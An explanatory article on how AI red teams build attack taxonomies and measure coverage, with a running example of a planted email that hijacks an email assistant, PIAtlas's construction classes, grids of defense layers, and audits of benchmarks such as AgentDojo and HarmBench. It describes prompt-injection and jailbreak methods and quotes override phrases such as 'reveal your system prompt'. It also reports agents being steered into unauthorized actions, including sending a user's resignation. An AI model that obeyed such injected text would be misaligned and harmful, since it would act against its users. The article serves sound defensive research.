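# Defender-built attack taxonomies and coverage in AI red teaming

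## What an attack taxonomy does in AI red teaming

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its failures. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term to war games. In 1812 the Prussian army adopted a tabletop exercise with blue pieces for its own forces and red ones for the enemy. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency used "red teams" to attack classified computer systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* in part as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". According to the entry, developers often collaborate in the work, so the people who test a system often work closely with those who defend it.

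An attack taxonomy is an organized list of attack types. Red teams use one to plan their tests and sort the results. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on language models, put the number of possible inputs of just 50 tokens (words or word fragments) at about 10^250. A team cannot try them all, so it needs a written list of the kinds of attack to choose from.

### A planted email

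A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), traces many security holes in language-model applications to this lack of separation.

Suppose a company gives its staff an AI assistant that can read and send email. An employee asks it to summarize the morning's messages. One message, from a stranger, ends with an instruction to send the latest meeting notes to an outside address, and the assistant does so.

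The stranger has carried out a prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions over those of its user or developer. This one is indirect because the attacker planted the text in something the model would later read. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the text into the assistant. The distinction matters because the victim of an indirect injection is often the user.

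A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what it was trained to refuse for safety reasons, such as instructions for making a weapon. The planted email is an injection but not a jailbreak, because sending meeting notes breaks no safety rule and the assistant would rightly do it if its owner asked. Damianakis and Psounis say that a jailbreak attacks safety training, whereas an injection overrides a trusted instruction, and that some attacks do both. NIST's glossary defines "jailbreak", one of the most common terms in the field, differently. It treats a jailbreak as something the system's primary user does, which leaves no obvious place for a forbidden request hidden in a stranger's document.

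### Success rates and coverage

Red teams usually report an attack success rate (ASR), which *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes as the fraction of attacks judged successful. If a team sends the assistant 50 different planted emails and it obeys ten, the ASR is 20%.

Many published success rates use a different unit. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that counts the attacker's goals and treats a goal as reached if any of up to K attempts works. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^K, so an attack that works 1% of the time scores about 60% when the attacker gets 90 tries. The rate also depends on how success is judged. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates harmful requests into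 languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. It succeeded on 96.0% of requests when success meant only that the reply contained no stock refusal phrase, but on 2.7% when a second language model checked for a specific, convincing answer. On one model, many of the supposed successes were just the request translated back into English.

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate (ASR) as an estimate of a probability that is defined only relative to a threat model. The threat model specifies what counts as success, the distribution of attacker goals, and the conditions under which the attacker works. A taxonomy shapes the last two by influencing which goals and methods go into the test pool, and in what proportions.

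Coverage is the other common measure. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025), a paper on opening red teaming to the public, uses the term to mean a comprehensive view of a system's "harm surface". Nobody has a complete list of what that surface contains, so nobody can compute the share a test covers. In practice, coverage is the share of a taxonomy's categories that a test exercises or, in a stricter sense, the share in which an attacker succeeds. A taxonomy has a blind spot if it omits a kind of attack, merges it with others or gives it almost no tests. A test can then exercise every category and still miss an attack that works.

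### One attack, several places to file it

Every taxonomy sorts by some property, its organizing axis, and the planted email has a place on each of the usual ones.

| Organizing axis | Where the email falls | Gaps the axis exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Theft of private information | Aims that no test pursues, such as disabling the assistant |
| Delivery channel | Body of an incoming email | Untried routes, such as calendar invitations or web pages |
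| Wording | Plain command, with no disguise or excuse | Untried phrasings, such as a false claim to be the boss |
| Defense bypassed | The barrier between trusted instructions and outside data | Protective layers that no attack has probed |

Suppose the red team now writes thirty emails, ten for each of the three goals that NIST's taxonomy connects with indirect injection: disrupting a service, corrupting its output and stealing private data. If all thirty are plain commands, the set covers every goal but only one kind of wording, and a chart sorted by goal would not show that gap. Similarly, if a team varied the wording but always targeted the meeting notes, a chart sorted by wording would not show that it had tested only one goal.

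NIST's taxonomy sorts attacks first by the attacker's goal and then by the access the attacker needs, so prompt injection appears in it several times. That suits a security officer who wants to know what could go wrong, but it shows little about how attackers phrase things. *AutoPI* (2026), a system that searches for injections automatically, uses a taxonomy that sorts only by wording, on the grounds that coverage otherwise gets mixed up with delivery and goal. But when Damianakis and Psounis, who built that taxonomy, reviewed thirteen publicly disclosed attacks, they found that the decisive trick in many of them was the delivery, which their taxonomy deliberately leaves out.

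An empty category can also mislead. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) arranges 507 attack types in a grid of four attacker targets by six defense layers. The planted email seems to belong in the cell for "information exfiltration" and "indirect injection", which contains no attack types. Yet the paper also places published tests on the grid, and two of them fall in that cell. The most likely explanation is that the taxonomy classifies such attacks as hijacking, because the model has to take an action to leak anything. If so, the cell is empty because of how the taxonomy classifies attacks, not because of what attackers do.

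Taxonomy writers have not agreed on a common scheme. Damianakis and Psounis collected 44 schemes with a total of 1,488 categories. Just over half of the categories described how an attack is worded, the remaining 709 covered other dimensions, and no two schemes divided up wording in the same way.

### From the list to the next model

The first use of a taxonomy is planning. Kennedy and colleagues report that the organizers of a public exercise, held alongside a security conference in October 2024, told red teamers to provoke failures in six risk categories taken from an existing typology. Automated attackers can also work from a taxonomy. *AutoPI* builds each injection from one entry in its taxonomy, then uses the same taxonomy to measure how varied its successful attacks are. Using one taxonomy for both saves work, but a kind of attack missing from it is hard to find, and the omission doesn't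 lower the diversity score.

Planned tests often become a benchmark, a fixed set of cases that other people can rerun. The benchmark's author writes templates for each category, such as a plain command with a blank for the request, and fills in the blanks. Categories with more templates then count for more in the overall attack success rate (ASR). If forty of fifty cases are plain commands, the overall ASR mostly measures how often plain commands succeed.

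Someone also has to label the results. Damianakis and Psounis had a language model label 8,663 attack texts and quote the words that justified each label. On 300 of them, its agreement with labels the first author had assigned blind was 0.97 out of 1 for the broad classes and 0.92 for the finer techniques. The labeling was consistent, but these scores cannot establish that the list is complete, because the model could choose only from entries already on it. An unfamiliar attack then tends to end up in the closest available category, and some categories grow large. In the taxonomy of Iyer and colleagues, 60 of the 507 entries each contain ten or more distinct attacks, and one, for altered images, contains 126. A single test in one of these catch-all categories is enough to mark every attack in it as covered.

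A taxonomy also gives a coverage figure, the share of its categories that a benchmark tests. AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark for AI agents, fills two of the 24 cells (8%) in the grid of Iyer and colleagues, but it covers four of the six classes (67%) in the wording taxonomy of Damianakis and Psounis. Both figures are correct, but each alone would give a reader a very different idea of how thorough the benchmark is.

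The last step is to train the system against the attacks found. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the full loop for an agent that operates a web browser. OpenAI trained a model to attack the agent. One attack it found was an email that made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI then trained the agent against the most effective attacks, giving priority to those that still worked, and shipped the new version to all Atlas users. OpenAI mentions no formal taxonomy, only a "new class" of attacks, and it reports that the search found strategies absent from both its human red teaming and outside reports. Such a search can therefore find attacks beyond a defender's own list, but the defender still can't train against attacks that nobody has found.

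### Who writes the lists

AI laboratories, security vendors, government agencies and non-profits all write attack taxonomies. OpenAI's 2024 work on the instruction hierarchy, a method that trains models to rank instructions by who sent them, sorts attacks by the privilege of their source. Iyer and colleagues at Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection for AI systems, drew 401 of their 507 attack types from 932 research papers and added the other 106 by reasoning about possible threats. Vassilev and colleagues, writing for NIST, used the research literature, conversations with experts and their own studies. They include people from Cisco and the UK's AI Security Institute as well as government and university staff. The non-profit MITRE maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI, as a counterpart to ATT&CK, its older catalogue for conventional computer intrusions.

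Academics contribute many taxonomies, including PIAtlas, Damianakis and Psounis's taxonomy of wording. Competition organizers can also draw on what contestants submit. HackAPrompt, a 2023 contest, produced a list of 29 techniques from its entries and the existing literature. The vendor Lakera has the largest collection of submissions, more than 40 million from its prompt-hacking game, Gandalf, but has not released the raw logs.

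Attack taxonomies fall into three groups, based on where their categories come from. A defender-built taxonomy takes its categories from the people who build or sell the defense, or from the parts of that defense. An attacker-crowdsourced taxonomy draws on what many outside attackers submitted in games, competitions or public forums. An incident-derived taxonomy draws on records of deployed systems being attacked or failing. Most real taxonomies draw on more than one of these sources.

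The Top 10 for LLM Applications is a ranking of security risks from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP). OWASP (2026) credits the latest edition to hundreds of AI security experts, and its sponsors and supporters include several companies that sell security products. For this edition, the project also checked the experts' ranking against thousands of real incidents. The experts ranked prompt injection first for the third year in a row, but it would not have made the top ten by raw incident counts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP's explanation is that teams defend heavily against prompt injection, so few clear cases reach a public database. That is plausible, but the counts alone cannot confirm it, since they would also be low if the experts were overrating the threat. In either case, a list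 based only on incidents would have directed red teams to other risks.

The position of a taxonomy's author may affect which attacks get tested, and that may in turn affect what people conclude about safety. Kennedy and colleagues report the criticism that in-house red teams favor categories the developer created over ones that users might articulate. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, point out that attackers go for the weakest link, whether it counts as an AI problem or a software problem. OpenAI, however, regards its position as an advantage, because it can see inside its own models, knows its defenses and has the computing power to search at scale. The effect of position is also hard to isolate. A vendor's list and a contest's list may differ because one is two years older, or because one covers chatbots and the other covers agents.

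A category missing from a taxonomy distorts a verdict on safety only if attacks of that kind work on the system being tested. If the defense stops them anyway, the verdict is still correct despite the gap. Comparing taxonomies can therefore reveal missing categories, but someone has to try the unlisted attacks to find out whether those gaps affect the verdict.

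## How a defense's design enters the list of attacks

An engineer who protects an AI assistant tends to think of the protection as a set of parts. One part ranks instructions, another filters incoming text, and another limits what the assistant may do. Those parts make convenient headings when the engineer lists attacks. Defenses can also shape the list less visibly, through the rules for adding a category, the policies that define harm, and the people who decide what a red team may test.

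### Categories named after defense layers

In a grid released in May 2026, Iyer and colleagues place each attack technique in the column of the defense layer it gets around. They define each layer by the attacks that would stop working if that defense worked perfectly.

| Column | Perfect defense that would stop these attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instructional | A model that never loses track of which instructions outrank which | An order to ignore all earlier instructions |
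| Persuasion and deception | Safety training that withstands social manipulation | An invented emergency |
| Obfuscation | A model that decodes every way of writing a message | A request in cipher |
| Cross-modal | Safety measures that work equally well on text, images and sound | A request inside a picture |
| Indirect injection | A model that always tells outside data from its user's and developer's instructions | The planted email |
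| Model internals | Protection at the level of the model's architecture | Tampering with the model's internal signals as it runs |

According to the paper, this principle emerged from how the techniques clustered, so the columns do not simply copy a product's parts. For 333 of the 507 attack types, their existing branch of the taxonomy determined the column. The team assigned the other 174 one by one, based on which layer each gets around.

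Defenses also affect how a taxonomy divides attacks into rows. Iyer and colleagues classify an attack that makes a model write malware as a bypass of safety training, but one that makes the model run the malware as hijacking. They separate the two because content filtering deals with harmful text, whereas harmful actions call for access control and sandboxing (running code where it can do no damage).

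Attacks that have to pass two layers don't fit neatly into the grid. In a variant of the planted email, the stranger wants the assistant to write something its safety training forbids, such as instructions for making a weapon. The text has to get the assistant to take orders from an email, which belongs under indirect injection. It also has to overcome the safety training, perhaps with a story about a museum exhibit, which belongs under persuasion. Perfecting either defense would stop the attack, so the thought experiment gives two answers where the grid allows only one.

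The cell where this attack would go, safety bypass by indirect injection, contains no attack types. Iyer and colleagues explain that any attack in it must beat two layers at once, and that demonstrated attacks typically carry a persuasive or disguised message inside the injected text. They give a similar reason for leaving the cell for stealing information through images or sound empty. A picture of the words "reveal your system prompt" (the developer's standing instructions) gets past a filter that reads only text, but the theft fails unless the model also follows the instruction.

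They keep both cells in the grid and count them when they audit benchmarks, so the problem is at least visible. But a red team choosing from the list will find no attack types in those cells. The combination is not unusual, since an attacker who expects a refusal will routinely add an excuse.

Labelers also disagree more about the layer than about the target. Iyer and colleagues had one language model sort the attacks and a second one reclassify 200 of them. The two models agreed on the target (the row) 94.5% of the time, but on both the target and the layer (the cell) only 80.5% of the time. Human annotators agreed on the cell for 86.1% of the 115 attacks they both labeled. A description of an attack often doesn't reveal which defense failed, though some disagreement is normal in any labeling.

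The attack GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) uses a model's own gradients to find a string of apparent gibberish that makes the model comply when an attacker adds the string to a forbidden request. In the grid, the string falls under obfuscation because it gets past input filters. The perfect defense for that column is a model that decodes everything, but the gibberish contains no message to decode, so it is unclear whether such a model would resist GCG.

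### A new class needs a defense

Damianakis and Psounis built PIAtlas, their October 2026 taxonomy, by starting from the model instead of its defenses. They held the attacker's request fixed and asked what else in the injected text the attacker could change to make the model comply.

Their answer is based on six decisions a model makes about a text. It interprets the words, identifies who they come from, ranks any instruction against those it already has, evaluates the reasons to obey, checks whether the request fits the circumstances, and chooses the form of its reply. The two researchers present this as a simplified description of a model's behavior, not its architecture. Each decision depends on one part of the text, and each part yields one construction class.

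| Construction class | What the attacker changes | Version of the planted email | Defenses aimed at the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | A bare order to send the notes | Training models to rank instructions; detecting drift from the user's task |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source | The order inside a tag that imitates a system message | Marking outside data off from instructions |
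| Obfuscation | The legibility of the text | The order in cipher | Decoding text before checking it; filters for encoded or improbable text |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply | A claim to be the employee's boss | Training against persuasion; verifying authority outside the prompt |
| Scenario framing | The situation or role | A claim that the assistant is now in test mode | Training that holds in any scenario; limits on personas |
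| Output coercion | The form of the response | A ban on asking the user to confirm | Checks on the model's output |

The classes apply to stretches of text rather than whole attacks, so one email can belong to several. A cipher inside a fake system tag is both obfuscation and structural spoofing. PIAtlas therefore avoids the grid's difficulty with attacks on two layers.

Nothing in the derivation requires a defense, although Damianakis and Psounis do point out that OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, gives guidance on five of the six decisions. (The exception is legibility.) Defenses enter through the rules for changing the list. A candidate becomes a seventh class only if it meets four criteria:

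1. It works through a mechanism that no existing class covers.
2. Nobody can recast it as a technique within an existing class without changing that mechanism.
3. It recurs in at least three independent public sources or disclosed incidents.
4. Some defense targets it, and that defense is distinct from those aimed at the existing classes.

The fourth and last criterion keeps the list practical, because every class comes with something a defender can try. But suppose an attack works in a wholly new way, three separate groups report it, and nobody has any idea how to stop it. It can't be a class because it fails the fourth criterion, and it can't be a technique within a class because it meets the second. Read literally, the rules keep it off the list until someone designs a defense, even though it is the attack a red team would most want listed.

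Nothing suggests that the rule has kept anything out so far. None of the earlier schemes that Damianakis and Psounis collected needed a seventh class, and they fit the most commonly proposed candidates into the existing classes. For example, they treat an attack that escalates gradually over a conversation as social engineering, and a forged record of the model's reasoning as structural spoofing. The fourth criterion doesn't require the defense to work, and security researchers usually propose one quickly. The third criterion may delay more attacks in practice, since anything new starts with a single source.

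The scope of PIAtlas leaves out far more than its admission rules do. Damianakis and Psounis set aside three things:

- **Delivery** is how the text reaches the model, including the channel, the file format and the way an attacker spreads it over several turns.
- **The goal** is the kind of thing the attacker asks for.
- **The search method** is how the attacker found the text, whether by hand or with an optimizer.

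On this view, a poisoned tool description, a planted memory and a message from another AI agent are new channels for familiar text. The distinction between delivery and obfuscation can be subtle. An instruction in an HTML comment counts as delivery, even though a person viewing the web page won't see it, while invisible Unicode characters that reach the model count as obfuscation. PIAtlas doesn't cover attacks that steer a model by altering an image's pixels without including readable words.

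These exclusions produce a clean organizing axis, and the paper states them openly. A further rule, which excludes any technique that acts on a human reader or a detector instead of on the model, is harder to defend. This rule fits awkwardly with obfuscation, which the paper explains by the gap between what defenses inspect and what a model can read. Many assistants sit behind a detector, and fooling it may be half of the attacker's work.

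### Harm categories from usage policies

Many test plans pair a list of attacks with a list of harms they should try to produce. Red teams often take the harms from a policy, so the categories follow what a company or government has already forbidden. AIR 2024, a catalogue of AI risks, drew its categories from government regulations and company policies. Meta's Llama Guard screens prompts and replies for hazards, and the categories in its 2024 versions come largely from a list by the industry consortium MLCommons. That list is part of the defense because it defines what the model looks for. A red team that tests with the same list learns how well the model catches the hazards its makers had in mind, but little about other hazards.

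The effect is easier to see in a cruder kind of list, the keyword list. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who do red teaming or work closely with it. One, an outside expert on risk management, helped test a government chatbot. He received four to five thousand sensitive terms compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor online opinion, and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would reproduce any of them. Another worked at a social media company whose AI comments on users' posts. The four members of his team were each responsible for a different set of keywords, and they discussed only the keywords they had received.

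A word filter is the obvious defense against such a list. A reply that expresses the same forbidden idea in other words may pass both the filter and the test, leaving the organization with a clean result for a harm it meant to prevent.

Policy can also set how much effort a category gets. An engineer at an e-commerce company told Ren and colleagues that her firm would aim to be "the second least" compliant in AI safety, on the theory that regulators go after the worst offender. A company with that attitude has little reason to look for harms that no regulator has named.

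Most lists of policy categories miss the planted email, because ordinary meeting notes are not forbidden content and a rule about what users may generate hardly covers what a stranger can make the assistant do. These categories are still useful in practice because someone with authority has already decided that each one matters, so a company can't easily dismiss a failure as a curiosity.

### What the organization lets a red team test

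A red team with a good taxonomy may still not be free to use all of it. Ren and colleagues found that red teamers in industry rarely decided alone what to test. They often negotiated their plans with developers and, when they worked for an outside firm, with the client.

One contractor described a test of weather-prediction software in which his team reached a backdoor, paused the sensors that fed the AI system and generated false disaster reports. Managers at first thought the reports might make good promotional material, but then became furious and ordered the team to stop the attacks. He concluded that they wanted the defenders to win. The flaw was in the system's architecture, and by his account the defense team could not fix it. An attack with no fix was therefore dropped from the test, whereas under the PIAtlas rules it would only lack a class.

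Timing makes this more likely. Eleven interviewees said red teaming took place after developers had finished the software, and in four cases it came just before release. By then, fixing a flaw in the basic design requires expensive rework and delays the product. Another contractor recalled that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later.

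Ren and colleagues also describe a problem that can arise when everyone cooperates. If the defense team sees the taxonomy before the test, it can reinforce the system against the listed patterns. Attacks from those categories then become less effective, and managers press the red team for something new. The risk expert's manager told testers to use their imaginations, because engineers would already have blocked any working strategy that was documented online. A red team could have checked whether those strategies still worked.

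Closeness to the defenders may also narrow what red teamers look for. A university researcher said that red teamers who know how developers trained a model look for bugs along the same lines, "getting into their defense trap and being less creative".

Red teaming is done largely to reinforce systems against known attacks. This does harm only if engineers block a few familiar examples and everyone then treats the category as closed, and it is unclear how often that happens. The claim about early review is the researchers' interpretation, based mainly on one man's account of what a manager said. More than half of the interviewees had less than a year of red-teaming experience, and several were university researchers who may have seen little of how companies negotiate. Ren and colleagues still suggest that red teams use their taxonomies to compare and combine strategies, which could help find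 blind spots.

### Four kinds of blind spot

A working attack can become a blind spot in four ways, and the distinction matters because the remedies differ.

A taxonomy may omit the attack. PIAtlas has no entry for altered pixels without readable words. The taxonomy of Iyer and colleagues has none for attacks during training, such as planting bad data, although their literature search found 414 types. Both papers state these limits, so a careful red team can use a second list to fill the gap, but an unintended omission is much harder to notice.

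An attack that a defense doesn't stop may be merged into a broader category. Iyer and colleagues recommend dividing their catch-all category for altered images into gradient-based changes, images from diffusion models, adversarial patches and typography. A defense that reads the words in a picture might stop the typographic attacks but not the patches. Dividing the category would reveal that, but it would not change the number of filled cells in the grid, because all four types belong in the same cell. A coverage figure based on cells therefore doesn't show whether attack types have been merged.

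Other attacks combine elements of two categories. The list includes both elements, but a team that tests one category at a time never tests them together. This problem is especially likely when columns are based on defense layers, since real systems have several layers and an attacker must often get past more than one. An attack that fits two categories can also leave a cell misleadingly empty. Iyer and colleagues found attacks in which altered patches of video made a model produce over 200 times as many tokens as usual. These attacks use images to disrupt a service, yet the cell for disrupting a service through images or sound is empty because the classification put such attacks in neighboring cells.

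Finally, an attack may be on the list and still get almost no tests. Iyer and colleagues added some attack types by reasoning about threats, including one that hides a message in audio and one that injects instructions through a calendar invitation. None of the papers they searched mentions either, so testers have no example from those papers to start from. Organizational pressure can also leave a well-known attack nearly untested, as when a manager assumes that the engineers have dealt with it. Adding categories won't fix this, so someone has to count the tests for each attack on the list.

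### The case for defender-built lists

Categories based on the attacker's point of view also have problems, which computer security researchers debated a quarter of a century ago. In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tested intrusion detection systems, which monitor computers and networks for signs of attack. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded the tests. The testers sorted attacks by the intruder's goal: denying service to others, getting into a machine from outside, gaining an administrator's powers or probing for weaknesses.

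McHugh, in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000), objected that grouping attacks by goal gives little indication of what a detector might observe. The "Denial of service" category included attacks on network protocols, on mail and web services, and on a machine's table of running processes. These attacks shared a goal but had "almost nothing in common" in the data that most detectors monitor. A good score in the category would not show which of them a detector could catch.

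Sorting by intent could also separate attacks that belong together. If someone sends a program more data than it has reserved memory for, the excess may crash the program or, if carefully prepared, make it run the sender's code. The Lincoln taxonomy put these two attacks in widely different classes, even though both exploit the same overflow.

McHugh suggested sorting attacks by the layer of network software they use. The Land, Ping of Death and Teardrop attacks would then go together, because none gets beyond the software that handles network packets, and an outside observer can spot all three from the structure of the packets. A SYN flood, which exploits the way computers open connections, would go in a higher class, because detecting it requires tracking the state of those connections. A defender could see from the class what a detector has to do, and perhaps build small, specialized detectors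 close to the vulnerable parts.

A better basis for the categories would not have fixed every problem with the Lincoln data. The data contained 114 attempts to gain administrator privileges, 34 break-ins from outside, 99 denials of service and 64 probes. McHugh called this mix unrealistic because probes were by far the most commonly reported hostile activity. An overall detection rate from such data was unlikely to match performance in the field, whoever had chosen the categories.

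McHugh left the job of building an alternative to others. Killourhy, Maxion and Tan (2004) built one from 25 attacks in *A defense-centric taxonomy based on attack manifestations*. They sorted the attacks by the anomalies each produced in a monitoring sensor's data, then used an intrusion detection system to confirm that the classes matched what it could detect. They mainly compared their taxonomy with a well-known one based on attackers' goals, and theirs better predicted whether a detector would catch a particular attack. A defender could therefore use it to judge how well a detector handles an entire class without trying every attack in that class.

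Twenty-five attacks is a small sample, and the comparison somewhat favored the sensor-based classes, because classes that describe what a sensor records ought to predict what a detector using that sensor will find. But defenders need that prediction, and goal-based categories did worse at it. The experiment is a good argument for starting from the defense when choosing or repairing a detector.

Some of the advantage should carry over to AI. People who built a system know about layers that an outsider would have to guess at, and a finding under "indirect injection" points them to the boundary between instructions and data. The analogy is weaker beyond that. An intrusion detector works on a defined stream of data, where a researcher can check whether an attack leaves a trace, but several of the layers that Iyer and colleagues use are ideals. Nobody can install a model that decodes everything,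 for example, so a column may point to a repair that doesn't exist. Iyer and colleagues also sorted attacks from descriptions in papers, which can't establish that a defense that stops one attack in a column will stop the others. An AI version of the 2004 experiment would test that by running many attacks from each column against the same defenses.

McHugh held that a taxonomy should both describe the relevant universe of attacks and give insight into the problem at hand, and he conceded that the Lincoln categories described the attacks fairly well. A coverage figure depends on that description because the list stands in for everything an attacker might do. The result from Killourhy and colleagues supports using a defender-built list to predict which attacks a defense will stop, but it gives no reason to think that the list is complete.

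## What common benchmarks test and leave out

Two audits from 2026 compare widely used benchmarks with long lists of attacks. Iyer and colleagues examined which targets and defense layers the benchmarks cover, and Damianakis and Psounis examined the wording of the injected texts. Both found large gaps, but part of each gap comes from the audit's counting method.

### Six benchmarks on a grid

Iyer and colleagues started with 932 papers from Promptfoo's LLM Security Database, published between 2023 and early 2026. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro read the papers and listed every named attack on a deployed model, which produced 6,366 mentions. Many were duplicates (GCG alone had 29 names), and merging them left 2,521 groups. About 5% of these matched one of the taxonomy's 507 attack types by name, and Gemini compared the rest with the list. In all, 2,360 groups fit into the taxonomy. The team reviewed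 the other 161 and dropped them as out of scope or not really attacks.

The team placed the benchmarks on the grid by hand. They read each benchmark's documentation, matched its attack methods to attack types and looked up the corresponding cell. A cell counts as fully covered if a benchmark has a dedicated suite or at least five methods for it, and as partly covered if the benchmark has one to four methods.

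The main audit includes three benchmarks. HarmBench applies 18 attack methods to 510 harmful behaviors that a model should refuse. InjecAgent (1,054 cases) and AgentDojo (629 cases) plant instructions in material that an agent reads through its tools. In the table, each number counts the attack types in a cell, and the names show which benchmarks test that cell.

| Target | Instructional | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Cross-modal | Indirect injection | Model internals |
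|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety bypass | 78, HarmBench (partly) | 108, HarmBench | 125, HarmBench | 53, HarmBench (partly) | 0 | 13 |
| Hijacking of system or tools | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45, InjecAgent and AgentDojo | 0 |
| Information theft | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0, InjecAgent and AgentDojo | 13 |
| Service disruption | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

Together the three benchmarks cover six of the 24 cells (25%), or four (17%) not counting the two that are only partly covered. InjecAgent and AgentDojo fall in the same two cells in Iyer and colleagues' table, although they write that no two of the benchmarks overlap. HarmBench shares no cells with the other two. Three more benchmarks, AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, all test jailbreaks and add no new cells.

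None of the six benchmarks covers service disruption or attacks on model internals, although published attacks of both kinds work. OverThink made nine leading reasoning models use up to 46 times as many tokens as usual while still answering correctly. A benchmark that grades only answers would record no failure, even though the owner's bill had multiplied. ThinkTrap cut a service to 1% of its capacity with five requests a minute.

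One attack on model internals suppresses the tokens a model would use to refuse. It had an attack success rate (ASR) of 96% on AdvBench's harmful requests, compared with 69% for GCG. The attacker needs some control over how the model generates text, which the sender of a planted email doesn't have. The gap in benchmark coverage therefore matters most to people who release a model's weights or let outsiders adjust its output.

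"No benchmark" here means none of these six. The three main ones date from 2024, and Iyer and colleagues themselves cite BenchOverflow, a 2026 paper that measures excessive output from plain-text prompts. They call their audit a lower bound on the gap in public testing because private test suites may cover more cells. This seems backwards, since adding benchmarks can only fill cells. A wider audit using this grid could find at most 18 empty cells.

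### What 25% and 80% mean

The same audit gives a coverage of 81% if each cell is weighted by its number of attack types, since the six covered cells contain 409 of the 507 types. Excluding the two that are only partly covered lowers this to 278 types, or 55%.

Iyer and colleagues prefer the 25% figure because the other one reflects how much attention researchers have given each kind of attack rather than how dangerous it is. Safety bypass accounts for 377 of the 507 types largely because researchers have written so much about jailbreaks. A benchmark that covers hundreds of jailbreaks doesn't help a company worried about denial-of-service attacks.

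Counting by cell, by contrast, gives the same weight to using obfuscation to disrupt a service, which has one attack type, as to using it to bypass safety training, which has 125. Neither figure reflects how often attackers use a method or how much damage it does.

The 80% figure includes every attack type in any cell where some benchmark has at least one test, whether or not that type has itself been tested. HarmBench's 18 methods can match at most 18 of the 364 types in its four cells, or about 5%. A defense could stop all 18 methods and still fail against most of the other types in those cells.

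The 25% figure may be too low for another reason. For the agent benchmarks, Iyer and colleagues assigned every attack to the indirect-injection column because the text arrives through a tool. But AgentDojo's templates include a message that claims to come from the user, "Emma Johnson", and asks the agent to do something else first. Damianakis and Psounis label 89% of AgentDojo's templates as social engineering. If those templates also counted as persuasion, they would fill two more cells, one for hijacking and one for information theft, and coverage would rise to eight of 24 cells, or 33%. However, the grid allows only one layer per attack, so the right classification depends on which defense one thinks the message defeats.

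### How reliable the grid audit is

Two experts reviewed 200 of Gemini's classifications, and 92% were correct by the paper's main measure. Accuracy was lowest for attacks that extract private information, at 73% of 15 cases. On the 115 cases that both experts coded, one accepted 92% of Gemini's choices and the other accepted 72%. In most of their disagreements, the stricter expert wanted a more specific entry in the same branch of the taxonomy.

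An expert also read 13 papers to look for attacks that Gemini had missed. Gemini had found 76 of 85. The nine it missed were all lesser-known, though some of the papers described them in as much detail as famous attacks in the same paragraph. This bias is a problem for an audit of blind spots, because lesser-known attacks are also the most likely to be missing from benchmarks.

The choice of papers adds some uncertainty. Promptfoo doesn't publish its criteria for including a paper, and the audit used only English-language preprints. Iyer and colleagues checked the database against an independent survey that cited 26 attack papers within its scope. Only eight were in the database, but the taxonomy already had a place for the techniques in the other 18, because papers in the database cited them. This is good evidence that the taxonomy covers the academic literature, but it provides little evidence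 about attacks that people have described only in forums or incident reports.

These problems hardly affect the 25% figure, because Iyer and colleagues mapped the benchmarks by hand. But they reported no agreement check for that mapping, as they did for the classification of attacks. The mistake about overlap suggests that it would have been useful to have a second person check the mapping.

### Many cases, few wordings

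Damianakis and Psounis labeled 4,663 attack templates from 13 benchmarks. Cases that differ only in the attacker's goal share a template. The table shows the percentage of templates in each PIAtlas class for eight of the benchmarks and for all 13 together. One template can belong to several classes. The last column counts the classes that appear in at least 5% of a benchmark's templates.

| Benchmark | Templates | Instruction manipulation | Structural spoofing | Obfuscation | Social engineering | Scenario framing | Output coercion | Classes |
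|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASB | 2,000 | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| InjecAgent | 105 | 100 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| AgentDojo | 36 | 100 | 94 | 8 | 89 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| AgentDyn | 11 | 100 | 82 | 9 | 64 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Open-Prompt-Injection | 19 | 100 | 84 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| BrowseSafe | 1,079 | 99 | 33 | 5 | 82 | 51 | 5 | 5 |
| PIArena | 495 | 97 | 42 | 15 | 40 | 4 | 57 | 5 |
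| CyberSecEval | 154 | 92 | 13 | 18 | 27 | 26 | 14 | 6 |
| All 13 | 4,663 | 99 | 35 | 5 | 29 | 14 | 8 | 6 |

Instruction manipulation appears in almost every benchmark because every injection gives an instruction, and PIAtlas puts a bare command with no other feature in this class. A benchmark with this class and one other therefore has only one kind of wording beyond a bare command.

The totals also depend heavily on ASB (Agent Security Bench), which supplies 43% of the templates. Its 2,000 templates consist of five wrappers, each repeated with 400 tool names. Without ASB, social engineering rises from 29% of templates to about 52%, and obfuscation from 5% to about 9%, so the figures for individual benchmarks are more informative than the overall shares.

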